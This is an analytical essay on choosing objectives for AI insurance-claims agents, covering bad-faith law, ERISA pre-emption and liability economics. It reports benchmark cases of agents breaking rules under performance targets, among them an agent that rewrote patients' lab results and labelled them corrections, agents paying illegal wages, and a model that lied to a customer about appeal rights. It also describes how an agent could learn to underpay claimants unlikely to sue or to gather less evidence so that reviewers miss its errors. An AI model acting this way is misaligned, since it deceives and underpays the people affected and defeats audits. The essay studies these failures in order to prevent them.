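Even then, it matters how the insurer uses the number. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $20 million on roof claims this year, but an unusually bad hailstorm raises what it owes to $26 million. If the $20 million was a forecast, the forecast was wrong and the insurer pays the full $26 million. But policyholders lose $6 million they were owed if it was a target that adjusters or an agent had to meet. The same budget figure can be either, so a court would need to know who received it, what happened when they missed it, and whether it could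 change the payment on an individual claim.

How the insurer set the target also matters. The goals in *Zilisch* looked bad because they were arbitrary. An insurer that audits 1,000 water claims, finds $400,000 of duplicate billing, and tells its agent to check for duplicate bills is trying to pay the right amount. Suppose it instead tells the agent to cut payments by $400,000. If contractors double-bill less and only $150,000 of duplicates turn up the next year, the agent can cut the other $250,000 only by underpaying valid claims.

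## Choosing an objective for a claims agent

An insurer that gives up payment targets still has to give its claims agent an objective. The statutes and decisions described so far forbid certain conduct but do not prescribe an objective, so the insurer has to work out which objectives would lead an agent toward that conduct.

### Four candidate objectives

In the formulas below, P is what the agent pays on a claim and A is what the insurer owes under the policy. E is the expected value, the average over the possibilities the evidence leaves open.

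Kurz (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers*, sets out a theoretical design for insurers in Austria and Germany, in which separate agents handle underwriting, claims, fraud and legal compliance. In essence, the claims agent aims for a *minimum payout*:

minimise the sum over all claims of E[P] + λ × Delay, subject to C ≤ P ≤ the policy limit

Here C is the least the contract requires the insurer to pay, and λ is the weight given to delay. Kurz's examples of delay costs are penalties and legal escalation, both of which fall on the insurer. On that reading, a homeowner's month-long wait for her floor affects the result only if it costs the insurer money. Another condition flags claims with high fraud scores for extra screening.

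An insurer could instead count every cost it expects, including lawsuits, and aim for *minimum cost*:

minimise E[P] + (chance that the claimant fights) × (expected cost if she does)

The insurer's lawyers might prefer this to minimum payout, because the risk of a lawsuit now gives the agent a reason to pay.

An *accuracy* objective ignores who might sue and aims for the amount owed:

minimise E|P − A|

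The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, so overpaying by $500 is as bad as underpaying by $500. The last candidate is *accuracy within the law*:

minimise E|P − A|, using only lawful ways of handling the claim

The added constraint covers conduct that the payment alone does not reveal, such as a late reply or a letter that misstates an exclusion.

If the agent knows what the insurer owes, minimum payout and accuracy lead to the same payment, because the smallest payment the contract allows is the amount owed. But working out that amount is most of an adjuster's job. Kurz's formula treats the type of claim as uncertain but the contractual minimum as known. A real agent would have to estimate the minimum, and each dollar it cut from the estimate would improve its score. Suppose replacing the homeowner's ruined floor would cost $8,000, and the agent could justify $6,500 by assuming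 a cheaper grade of wood. The lower figure improves the agent's score by $1,500 under minimum payout. It worsens the score by the same amount under accuracy, provided that someone other than the agent decides what the insurer owed.

### Four cases under each objective

Suppose each lawsuit costs the insurer $12,000 in legal fees whether it wins or loses, and a court also makes it pay whatever it owed. The agent can pay in full or refuse. The example leaves out bad-faith damages. The dollar figures in the minimum-cost column are the expected cost of refusing, which the agent compares with the cost of paying.

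| Case | Minimum payout | Minimum cost | Accuracy | Accuracy within the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid $8,000 claim, 2% chance of a lawsuit | Pays, if it estimates the minimum honestly | Refuses ($400) | Pays | Pays on time |
| Invalid $8,000 claim, 80% chance of a lawsuit | Refuses | Pays ($9,600) | Refuses | Refuses, with accurate written reasons |
| Debatable $8,000 claim, 60% likely to be valid, 10% chance of a lawsuit | No clear answer | Refuses ($1,680) | Pays | Investigates both sides, then pays if the claim still looks valid |
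| $1,500 hotel benefit nobody requested, 1% chance of a lawsuit | Says nothing | Says nothing ($135) | Depends on whether A includes unrequested benefits | Tells her about it where the law requires |

The minimum-cost agent gets both clear cases wrong. It refuses the valid claim because a 2% chance of losing $20,000 costs only $400 on average, and it pays the invalid one because contesting it would cost more. If the homeowner with the valid claim had seemed 50% likely to sue, refusing would have cost $10,000 on average, so the agent would have paid the $8,000. Two neighbours with the same policy and the same leak would get different answers if one seemed more than 40% likely to sue and the other less. Bad-faith damages would change that threshold, but the agent would still treat claimants differently based on how likely they are to sue.

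Poorer claimants would probably do worst under a minimum-cost agent. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that help patients get care, cites evidence that patients in households with incomes under $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial. The agent could exploit this without knowing anyone's income, by checking whether the claimant has a lawyer or has complained before.

Kurz's formula does not specify which minimum to use for the debatable claim, where the contractual minimum is either $8,000 or nothing and the agent cannot tell which. An agent that must never pay less than the minimum would have to pay every plausible claim in full, while one that assumes the lowest possible minimum would refuse them all.

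The most accurate payment depends on how the insurer measures error. Paying the $8,000 has an expected error of $3,200 and refusing has one of $4,800, so the agent pays. If the insurer squares each error before averaging, as statisticians often do, the best payment is $4,800, which is the wrong amount whether or not the claim is valid. Squaring makes more sense when the dispute is over the value of a loss and any figure in a range could be right. The insurer can also weight underpayment and overpayment differently. If it counts a dollar of underpayment as twice as bad, the agent pays any claim more than one-third likely to be valid.

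### Which of these conclusions are law

If an insurer knows that a claim is valid and refuses it because the policyholder is unlikely to sue, it commits bad faith under the *Anderson* test. Iowa and Alabama, whose rules favour insurers more, do not protect that refusal either. In California, the insurer must also tell the homeowner about the hotel benefit.

The law does not generally require accuracy, though. Under *Bellville*, an Iowa insurer can refuse a claim that is 60% likely to be valid if the insurer has an objectively reasonable basis for disputing it. The cases also do not forbid an insurer from paying an invalid claim to avoid a more expensive lawsuit. Other policyholders bear some of the cost of that payment, but they have no evident legal claim against the insurer for it.

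The rest is inference. The payment-cap cases suggest that a jury could treat choosing minimum cost as a decision to underpay people who will not fight, especially if the insurer's own tests had shown that the agent did this. An insurer would have a reasonable defence if it chose minimum payout and had outsiders check its estimates of the contractual minimum, but a better one if it chose accuracy, because its agent would not be rewarded for underpaying.

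### Measuring what the insurer owes

To train or test an agent for accuracy, developers need past claims for which someone has established the amount owed. The easiest records to get are the insurer's own decisions. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (Mo, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on millions of past warranty claims to recommend corrective action, and reports that this brought the model's output closer to real operational data. This is a reasonable way to speed up adjusters' work, but, as with Colossus, a model that matches past decisions also reproduces their mistakes.

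A better source is the blind re-review by experienced adjusters that insurers can also use to audit investigations. *InsClaimBench* (2026) gives some idea of how often experts agree. Researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities had four claims experts, working in two pairs, assess about a tenth of a large set of invented claims without seeing the answers. The experts calculated the correct payment about 96% of the time, and the two members of each pair agreed on about 91% of yes-or-no judgments. Agreement on real files would probably be lower, because they have gaps and contradictions that the invented claims did not.

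Disagreement between reviewers is useful because it shows which claims are truly debatable. Suppose three reviewers value the floor at $7,000, $8,000 and $9,500. It is better to score the agent against the middle figure and check that its errors fall about equally above and below it. If the insurer counted any payment in the range as correct, an agent under even slight pressure to save money would pay $7,000 every time.

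Re-review has a more serious weakness if reviewers see only the file the agent assembled. If the agent never asked the plumber when the pipe split, a reviewer with the same papers may repeat the agent's mistake and mark its decision correct. An agent could learn to gather less evidence, since reviewers would then find less in the file to contradict its decisions. Reviewers therefore need to be able to gather evidence themselves, for example by calling the plumber, for at least some claims.

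Information can also be lost before a file reaches the insurer. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) gives the example of a prior-authorization request that lists only two diagnoses, to which a medical model assigned a combined probability of 70%. The insurer doesn't see the possible diagnoses that make up the other 30%. If the request included them all, the coverage rule in the example would approve it, though other rules could deny it for the same patient. An audit that starts from the listed diagnoses would not find the omission.

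Insurers can sample unappealed claims at random, as suggested for UnitedHealth's denials, but they should include claims they paid, because claimants may never complain about a low payment. A purely random sample of all claims would contain few appeals, which are often the most informative cases, so an insurer can audit appealed claims at a higher rate and weight the results to correct for it. If it audits one in five appealed claims and one in 100 of the rest, each appealed claim in the audit should count five times and each of the others 100 times.

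Successful appeals are easy-to-collect evidence of wrongful denials, but they give a distorted picture if developers treat every other denial as correct. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 500 claims from richer households and 500 from poorer ones. If 10% of the richer households and 2% of the poorer ones appeal, and all of them win, the insurer will record 50 mistakes against the richer group and 10 against the poorer. An agent trained on those records would learn to be more careful with richer households' claims. Insurers can make better use of a successful appeal by looking for the same mistake in claims from people who did not appeal.

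### Whether language models can find the right amount

*InsClaimBench* also tested six language models on the full set of 3,780 invented auto, property and health claims. The models made the right decision about whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. These results are well below the experts', but the comparison is uneven because the experts had the detailed coverage rules, while the models decided whether to pay from the claim file alone.

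When the researchers did supply the rules and asked about them one at a time, the best model was right 95% of the time, but it got every rule right in only 37% of claims. Most of that drop comes from the number of rules in each claim. A claim involved about 23 rules on average, and a model that is right 95.5% of the time on each of 23 independent questions would get them all right about 35% of the time.

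In 48% to 67% of claims, a model reached the correct decision to pay or refuse despite misjudging at least one rule. That might be acceptable for a prediction tool. But an agent that also writes the denial letter could refuse an invalid claim for a false reason, and the letter could then violate an unfair claims practices act.

All six models did worst on identifying what happened and what caused the loss, with 70% to 76% accuracy. The dispute over the homeowner's pipe raises this kind of question. The researchers also changed selected facts in each file to see whether the models' judgments changed. When a new fact should have reversed a broader judgment, such as whether an exclusion applied, the models missed the change 29% to 40% of the time, even when their original judgment had been correct. An agent with that weakness might keep refusing a claim after the policyholder had corrected the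 facts.

Agents also have to finish the work. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulator where they review requests for treatment as a health insurer's staff would. An agent must check the plan's policy, pass the case through nurse and physician reviews, and issue a decision. The best of 30 combinations of model and software successfully completed 41.3% of these reviews. A review failed if any required step was wrong, so a failure did not always mean a wrong decision. When GPT-5.5 had to do all 25 reviews in one session, its success rate fell from 32% to 2.7%, largely because it left cases unfinished. Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, and an insurer can assign one case per session. But an unfinished review still leaves a patient waiting, and a measure of payment accuracy would miss that delay because it counts only decided claims.

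Another approach is to have a model translate a policy into formal rules that ordinary software can apply. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) tests both this approach and asking the model directly, using seven models and nine coverage questions about a simplified hospital policy. Translation helps an insurer because a person can check a translated exclusion once, before the software applies it to thousands of claims. Nine questions about one policy are too few to establish how well this works on real claims.

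### Whether agents keep rules under pressure

The objective of accuracy within the law works only if the agent obeys its constraints even when breaking them would improve its score. Several recent experiments tested this in other kinds of work, and results varied widely between models.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated jobs, each with a performance target that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. One version of each job ordered the agent to meet the target, and another only described the benefit of meeting it. Serious violations ranged from none for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% of runs for Grok 4.20. In one job, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a medical trial but found only 30. It rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and called the changes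 data corrections. A claims agent with a payment target could similarly alter a repair estimate.

Seven of the 11 models that committed violations classified at least 82% of their own violations as unethical when Li and colleagues later showed them the record. Asking an agent whether it handled a claim fairly could therefore help an auditor, but an agent that can identify a violation may still commit one. Li and colleagues deliberately built loopholes into the jobs, so their percentages do not estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary use.

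*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested objectives more like minimum payout. Its eight models made 828 economic decisions, such as setting wages and trading investments, and broke rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of the actions they took. Violations were most common in the two settings where the goal pushed directly against a limit, such as cutting labour costs while respecting a minimum wage. Minimum payout likewise pushes payments down towards a floor. No model exceeded an investment limit when a user explicitly asked it to, but two did so more than 90% of the time when they had only a profit target.

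Ling and colleagues then ran agents for 30 rounds and made the target harder every ten rounds. In the wage test, the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models paid illegal wages in the last ten rounds. None did in parallel runs where the target stayed at its first, achievable level. An insurer that held its agent to the roof-claims budget after a hailstorm would likewise give it a target it could not legally meet. These runs suggest that removing an impossible target may protect claimants more reliably than adding another rule.

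A minimum-cost agent gets information about the likelihood and size of the penalty for breaching each of its legal duties, and this information can also lead a model to break rules it would otherwise follow. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models buy printer toner for a company under a rule that required certified suppliers, who charged nearly twice as much. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt contained only the rule, but it complied 34% of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. It returned to full compliance when the fine was large and an audit likely. Five models complied every time even with the small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

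Pressure from inside the company had similar effects. When the prompt described the regulation as a fact instead of a command and added a board policy of minimising costs, five models complied at most 4% of the time. The agents mentioned the regulation in 96% of their explanations for breaking it, so an insurer that reads these explanations would probably catch many such violations, though it would miss violations the agent doesn't mention.

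Targets can also make agents pay too much. In a test from *EAIR* (2026), groups of AI agents could compensate customers up to a cap of $40 per quarter. They exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, nearly always because several agents each made a payment that was allowed on its own. Stronger pressure to meet performance targets raised the average total from $62.83 to $71.96 without improving the service. An insurer that replaced its cost target with one for customer satisfaction could end up overpaying in the same way.

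Li and colleagues conclude that developers should train agents to treat legal rules as limits on which strategies they may consider, rather than as penalties to weigh against success. Kurz's design includes both approaches. Its formula for the whole company subtracts a penalty for each violation, so a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty for breaking the law, but its compliance agent blocks any unlawful action. For a claims agent, blocking is better where software can check the rule, as with a deadline or a quotation from the policy.

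### Building legal duties into agents

Advocates of law-following AI want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. A claims agent would then need to know which actions are lawful, but much of bad-faith law depends on what is reasonable. Kurz's compliance agent could easily block a letter sent on day 16 when the deadline was 15 days, but it would have to decide what a damaged floor was worth before it could block a $6,500 offer on one worth $8,000.

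A law-following agent would still need the right objective, because one that aimed for minimum payout could refuse every debatable claim in Iowa.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) draws on agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. It argues that developers should add two of that law's duties, loyalty and disclosure, to the values they train into AI systems. Loyalty means acting for the benefit of the principal, the person the agent represents. Disclosure means telling others whom the agent represents. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The customer may never learn that she overpaid. Riedl and Desai would require loyalty except where it would break the law.

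In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) add that courts should not simply apply the rules made for human agents to software, since software does not respond to penalties as people do. The paper uses agency law as a list of harms to prevent and goals to meet, and leaves the technical methods to developers.

These proposals fit a shopping agent better than a claims agent. The shopper is the shopping agent's principal, but a claims agent represents the insurer, and the homeowner is on the other side of the transaction. If the agent were guided only by loyalty, it would try to save the insurer money. But the insurer owes the homeowner a duty of good faith, so one could object that its agent has to serve both of them. An agent that tried to please both might pay too much on a padded invoice, or win the homeowner's trust and then use what she says against her.

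The objection is weaker than it looks, because a human adjuster also works for the insurer and still has to carry out the insurer's duties to the policyholder. Riedl and Desai's exception for unlawful acts limits an AI agent in the same way. An agent that aims for accuracy also faces no conflict over the amount owed, because the correct figure is the same whichever side it works for. When the insurer defends the policyholder against someone else's claim, the joint-loss rule already determines how the agent should weigh the insurer's interests against the policyholder's.

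The conflict is harder to avoid in conversation. Suppose the homeowner asks whether she should accept $6,500 for her floor. *Egan* required the insurer to look for facts that support her claim, but it did not make the insurer her adviser. The agent could tell her that it works for the insurer, explain how it reached the figure and what evidence might raise it, and suggest that she get an independent estimate. This would satisfy Riedl and Desai's disclosure duty, and she would not mistake the agent for her own representative. She could also use her own agent, like the patient advocates in *BABA-Bench*.

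The way developers rank instructions makes the homeowner's position worse. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's published rules from February 2025 required models to obey the platform first, then the business that built the application, and then the user. In a claim, the insurer or its vendor writes the application's instructions, and the homeowner is only a user. Even a correct legal argument from her would rank below an instruction to keep payments low. Her protection then depends on what the insurer wrote and on what the developer trained the model to refuse.

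*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a transcript of an insurance test under what the paper calls its instructed condition. Claude Sonnet 5 told a customer that there was no way to appeal the denial of an MRI scan. When the customer questioned this, the model said that an appeals process existed but falsely said that the deadline had passed. One transcript does not show how often this happens. But an insurer's own safeguards are of little use if the insurer gives the bad instruction, so policyholders would benefit if developers trained models never to mislead anyone about a right to appeal, whoever asks them to.

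## When liability makes wrongful denial unprofitable

An insurer that gives its claims agent an honest objective gives up whatever it could have made by refusing valid claims. How much that is depends on what a wrongful refusal would cost it later. Let B be the amount the insurer owes on a valid claim, p the chance that a court holds it liable for refusing, c its litigation cost, and D the damages it must pay beyond the benefits. The insurer gains by refusing whenever

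p(B + c + D) < B

The left side is the expected cost of refusing, and the right side is the money the insurer keeps.

### How large the extra damages must be

Suppose a valid claim is worth $10,000, litigation costs $5,000 and the insurer has a 10% chance of being held liable. Without extra damages, refusing the claim costs the insurer $1,500 on average and saves it $10,000, a net gain of $8,500. The extra damages, D, must reach $85,000 to remove that gain.

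An award of $85,000 on a $10,000 claim has to cancel what the insurer kept from people who didn't win as well, because for every policyholder who wins, nine others with equally valid claims got nothing. This is the economic reason for allowing damages beyond the benefits, though the award can look excessive to someone who sees only the case in court.

| Chance of liability | Extra damages needed on the $10,000 claim |
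|---|---|
| 67% | $0 |
| 50% | $5,000 |
| 10% | $85,000 |
| 2% | $485,000 |
| 1% | $985,000 |

Courts cannot go far down this table. Under the 2003 *Campbell* decision, punitive damages can rarely exceed nine times compensatory damages. If the $10,000 in benefits were the only compensation, punitive damages would be limited to $90,000, and refusing to pay would still be profitable whenever the chance of liability was below about 9.5%. An award for distress would raise the limit, and courts can exceed it in a few egregious cases.

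The formula also overstates the threat, because a policyholder can prove that the insurer owed her money without proving bad faith, as Cherri Walker did in Alabama. If only one in five successful policyholders also proved bad faith, D would have to be $425,000 instead of $85,000. But the formula understates the threat in another way, because it leaves out the legal fees an insurer pays even when it wins.

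### Why so few denials are challenged

Small claims lower p, the chance that a refused patient sues and wins, because a lawyer would charge more than the claim is worth. Suzanne Kisting-Leung's ultrasound cost $198. If her insurer expected each successful lawsuit to cost it $5,000, it would save money by paying such bills once p rose above about 4%. Hardly anyone sues over $198, though, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the insurer little reason to pay.

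Secrecy about software mostly affects the extra damages for bad faith. A policyholder can seek denied benefits without knowing how the insurer reached its decision, but in most states she needs to know a good deal about that process to prove bad faith. If the denial letter looks like any other, she may never ask whether a person read her file. Kisting-Leung suspected that software was involved but picked the wrong system, which ended her claim over PxDx.

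The best figures on how often people challenge denials come from health insurance appeals, which are cheaper and easier than lawsuits. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills after treatment, in plans that people buy themselves on the federal marketplace. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives reversal rates for 2025, but insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

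| Plans | Year | Decisions counted | Share appealed | Appeals that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 2024 | 4.1 million denied requests | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage | 2025 | Standard requests, six large insurers | Not published | 67% |
| Marketplace | 2024 | About 85 million denied in-network bills | About 0.3% | 34% |
| Marketplace | 2025 | Standard requests, eight large insurers | Not published | 43% |

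The drop from 80.7% to 67% does not show that appeals got harder to win, because the 2025 figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests.

Multiplying the two rates for 2024 shows that appeals overturned about 9.3% of denials in Medicare Advantage and about 0.1% in the marketplace plans. At the Medicare Advantage rate, an insurer that denied a valid $10,000 request would keep about $9,070 on average if reversal on appeal were its only risk. The risk of reversal is probably higher for valid requests, since people who make them have more reason to appeal and a better chance of winning. Many of the marketplace denials were also not worth appealing. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as duplicate bills, and only 5% concerned medical necessity.

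How often denials are appealed depends partly on how easy the law makes it. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Marketplace patients have to request outside review, and they did so for only about 4% of the denials that insurers upheld. In a 2023 survey cited by KFF, just 34% of marketplace enrollees knew they had this right, compared with 58% of people on Medicare. Federal inspectors have suggested that automatic review gives insurers a reason to consider the first appeal more carefully, which might explain the higher reversal rate in Medicare Advantage.

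Raising p in this way is cheaper than holding more trials, but appeals alone cannot make refusal unprofitable. An insurer that loses an appeal pays only what it already owed, so without a penalty, refusing saves money as long as some people don't appeal. In Medicare Advantage, that penalty cannot come from state bad-faith law if other courts follow *Lokken* on pre-emption.

### Employer health plans

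For most people who get health coverage through a job, D is close to zero by law. Congress passed ERISA in 1974 to protect workers' pensions after failures such as the closure of Studebaker's Indiana factory, as MDLinx's *How a 52-year-old law meant to protect worker pensions gives health insurers* describes. But the statute also covers health and disability benefits, and it displaces state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan, except those that regulate insurance.

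Everate Dedeaux relied on that exception. He hurt his back at work in Mississippi in 1975, and his employer's disability insurer, Pilot Life, stopped paying him after two years. Over the next three years it restarted and stopped his benefits several times. He sued for the benefits, $250,000 for distress and $500,000 in punitive damages.

In *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987), a unanimous Supreme Court held that ERISA pre-empted Dedeaux's suit. The Court reasoned that Mississippi's bad-faith rule did not count as insurance regulation because it came from general principles that allowed punitive damages for breach of any contract. That reason might not apply to a state whose rule was written for insurers. But the Court gave the most weight to its conclusion that Congress meant ERISA's remedies to be the only ones, and that reason applies in every state.

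Those remedies are the unpaid benefits, a ruling on future benefits, an injunction against improper refusals and, for a breach of fiduciary duty, removal of the fiduciary. A judge may also award attorney's fees. The formula therefore no longer includes the $750,000 that Dedeaux wanted beyond his benefits, and only c can increase. If the insurer in the earlier example had to pay $15,000 towards the claimant's lawyer, refusing would still be profitable unless the chance of liability was above one in three.

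The Court defended this as Congress's balance between fair claims handling and encouraging employers to set up plans. The argument has some force, because employers offer many benefits voluntarily and some might stop if large verdicts made the plans expensive, but it does not help a worker whose insurer refuses a valid claim.

Texas took another route and made health plans liable by statute for failing to use ordinary care in treatment decisions. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed Vioxx for his arthritis, but Aetna refused to pay for it. Davila took a different drug and, by his account, had a reaction that put him in the hospital. Ruby Calad had major surgery, and a Cigna nurse decided she did not qualify for more than one day in the hospital. Calad went home and came back with complications.

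Juan Davila and Ruby Calad both sued under the Texas Health Care Liability Act and lost in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004). The Supreme Court held that ERISA displaces any state claim that duplicates, supplements or supplants its remedies. A patient's state claim fails if she could have sued for the benefit under ERISA and the insurer broke no legal duty independent of the plan. The Court noted that Davila and Calad could have paid for the care themselves and sought reimbursement, or asked a judge for an urgent order. Many patients cannot afford to pay for care themselves, and few have time to seek a court order.

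For Davila, B was the price of a prescription, and the insurer would have owed the same benefits however badly he was hurt. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Breyer, agreed that precedent required the result but called for Congress or the Court to reconsider a "regulatory vacuum". She also mentioned that a patient might get around it by suing the insurer as a fiduciary and asking the court to make the patient whole.

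The plaintiffs in the Cigna case over PxDx are pursuing a fiduciary claim, and Reed Smith notes that members can also seek injunctions. An order to stop using a tool ends the insurer's future savings from it but lets the insurer keep what it has already saved. An insurer that expected such an order five years after launch could still find the tool worth using.

Nearly 157 million Americans had employer coverage in 2024, according to Georgetown CHIR's *Employer-Sponsored Insurance*, although that total includes government workers, whose plans ERISA generally exempts. Roosevelt Forward's *How a 1974 Law Made AI-Powered Insurance Denials All But Impossible* (2025) reports that roughly two-thirds of covered workers are in plans that their employers fund themselves. The bar on bad-faith suits also applies when an employer buys an ordinary group policy, as Dedeaux's did. In a self-funded plan,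 though, the employer keeps the $10,000 when a claim is refused, while the insurer collects a fee for running the plan. The insurer then has a reason to refuse valid claims only if employers reward administrators who spend less.

### Regulating the software's makers

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks states can still regulate the software. Her article on coverage algorithms "in the shadow of ERISA" is due to appear in the Michigan Law Review in 2027. *Profiling Indiana Univ Prof. Jennifer Oliva* (2026), a blog post that relies on a summary by ChatGPT, outlines her argument. Vendors design these tools as standard products and sell them to many plans, so in her view a state that requires vendors to validate them before sale is regulating product safety, which ERISA leaves to the states. Oliva would have new state offices enforce the rules and monitor how the tools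 perform after sale.

In her earlier essay, *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms*, Oliva (2025) instead wanted the Food and Drug Administration, which already vets some software that doctors use on patients, to review coverage software too, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care*.

Validation would reduce the number of wrongful denials, which would help patients who would never sue more than a higher D would. It would not raise D, so a patient like Davila would still recover nothing for his injury. The legal risk is that an insurer could argue that any rule about which software a plan may use is a rule about how the plan decides claims. *Pilot Life* read "relate to" broadly enough to make that a serious argument. Vendors and insurers are also hard to separate in practice, since UnitedHealth owns the company that runs nH Predict.

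Language-model agents would be harder to regulate this way than prediction tools, because an insurer could change the instructions for a vendor's agent after the agent had passed every test. A state would have to test the agent with each insurer's instructions, which looks much more like regulating the plan.

### What automation changes

The formula treats each refusal as a separate decision. With a claims agent, one choice about training or instructions can decide thousands of claims, and the insurer may not know it has made that choice.

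Suppose a flaw in an agent makes it refuse 300 valid $10,000 claims a year. With a 10% chance of liability and no extra damages, the insurer gains $2.55 million a year from the flaw. If auditors find the flaw and the insurer fixes it, the insurer loses that money and also pays the auditors. So an insurer can profit from such a flaw by not looking for it.

If D were $120,000, each wrongful refusal would instead cost the insurer $3,500 more than it saved. The flaw would cost the insurer $1.05 million a year, and an audit would pay for itself. But where bad faith requires knowledge or recklessness, D is usually zero for a flaw nobody has noticed. The recklessness rule is important for automated claims because it can make an insurer liable for failing to look for such flaws.

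Extra damages that are large enough on average to deter wrongful denial can still fail if software can predict which claimants are unlikely to sue. Suppose 1,000 people have valid $10,000 claims. If refused, 900 of them each have a 2% chance of holding the insurer liable, and the other 100 each have an 82% chance. The average chance is 10%, so with D at $85,000, an insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart gains nothing by refusing everyone. An insurer that can tell them apart will pay the 100 a total of $1 million and refuse the 900, at an expected cost of $1.8 million. It then expects to spend $2.8 million instead of the $10 million it owes. D would have to be $485,000 to deter it from refusing the 900.

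An agent could learn this pattern without being told to. If developers score it on total payments after appeals, a refusal raises its score when the claimant accepts it and lowers it when an appeal succeeds. The Regulatory Review reports Oliva's warning that a Medicare Advantage plan could use a model to pick out expensive patients who are unlikely to live through a long appeal. No insurer is known to have done this. An insurer can check its own agent by adding a lawyer's name to otherwise identical files and seeing whether the decisions change.

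**Class actions.** A class action could remove the advantage of refusing claimants who are unlikely to sue, because it can cover people who would never have sued. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 10,000 claims of $10,000 each. A class has a 30% chance of winning for all of them, and the litigation costs the insurer $5 million, or $500 a claim. Extra damages of about $22,800 per claim would remove the gain from refusing, compared with $85,000 when each policyholder sues alone with a 10% chance.

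Schwarcz expects shared records to make such suits easier, but some questions would still have to be decided claim by claim. If an insurer told its agent to treat corrosion as proof of a slow leak, a court could decide once for the whole class whether that instruction was reasonable. It would still have to find out whose pipes had burst suddenly and how much each person lost. Class actions probably work best where a corrected version of the agent can rework all the old files, with people checking a sample. The UnitedHealth and Cigna suits have not yet tested how widely this approach could be used.

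### Whether reputation could do the same work

Alan Sykes, a law professor and economist, questioned in 1996 whether insurers need the threat of extra damages. An insurer that cheats policyholders may lose customers, and one that wants to attract them can promise fair treatment in the contract. Courts may also mistake an honest dispute for a dishonest refusal, and large damages then punish insurers for denying claims they had good reason to doubt.

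The formula can include reputation as the future profit the insurer loses by refusing a claim. In the first example, that loss would have to reach $8,500 to cancel the gain from refusing. If a customer brings in $200 of profit a year and would have stayed for ten more years, losing her costs the insurer $2,000. The insurer would have to lose more than four such customers over each wrongful refusal. That could happen after a newspaper story, but it is unlikely after a single denial that gets no publicity.

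Schwarcz's reply to the market argument against human review applies here too. He says buyers can see very little of how a company handles claims and find it hard to imagine a future claim in any detail.

Published denial rates give buyers limited help in comparing insurers. According to KFF, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024, while Elevance denied only 4.2%. But Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both denied about 13 requests for every 100 members. The rates also don't show how many of those denials were wrong.

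Sykes's argument works better for large employers. A company with 5,000 workers sees hundreds of claims a year, hears complaints about them, and can hire someone to audit a sample. It can also write penalties into its contract with the insurer. But an employer that funds its own plan saves money when the insurer refuses a claim, so it may not object until its workers do.

His worry about courts depends on how well judges and juries can tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one. The fairly debatable defence already protects insurers from many mistaken findings of bad faith, and complete logs from a claims agent could further reduce such mistakes.

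Automation could also make reputation a stronger deterrent to wrongful denial than it is now. A human claims department is hard to test from outside because every adjuster is different. An independent group could run the same 500 invented claims through each insurer's agent and publish how often each agent paid the right amount. Insurers would have to give the group access to the version that handles real claims, and the group would have to repeat the test whenever an insurer changed its agent's instructions. Insurers that expected to do badly would have little reason to give that access.

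## Whether liability causes overpayment and defensive handling

Extra damages make it risky to refuse any claim, even an invalid one. Suppose an insurer refuses an invalid $10,000 claim and a court mistakenly holds it liable. The insurer would have to pay the $10,000 claim, $5,000 in litigation costs and $85,000 in extra damages, for a total of $100,000. If the chance of that mistake exceeds 10%, the insurer saves money on average by paying the claim.

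For q to be that high, enough people with invalid claims have to sue and win. If one in five sued, courts would have to get half of those cases wrong. But the calculation leaves out the insurer's legal costs when it wins. If the insurer knew that a claimant would sue, it would expect to spend $5,000 on lawyers whether it won or lost, and paying her claim would be cheaper once the chance of losing passed about 5%.

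Damages can deter wrongful refusals without causing overpayment only if courts hold insurers liable more often for refusing valid claims than for refusing invalid ones. If the chances of liability are 10% and 2%, any award between $85,000 and $485,000 achieves this, provided the insurer knows which claims are valid. Insurers often don't know, and in that case an award at the bottom of the range leads them to pay only the claims they are certain are valid, while an award at the top leads them to pay every claim. An award of about $152,000 would lead them to pay the claims that are more likely valid than not, but jurors deciding one case have no practical way to aim for that amount.

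### What the fairly debatable defence costs

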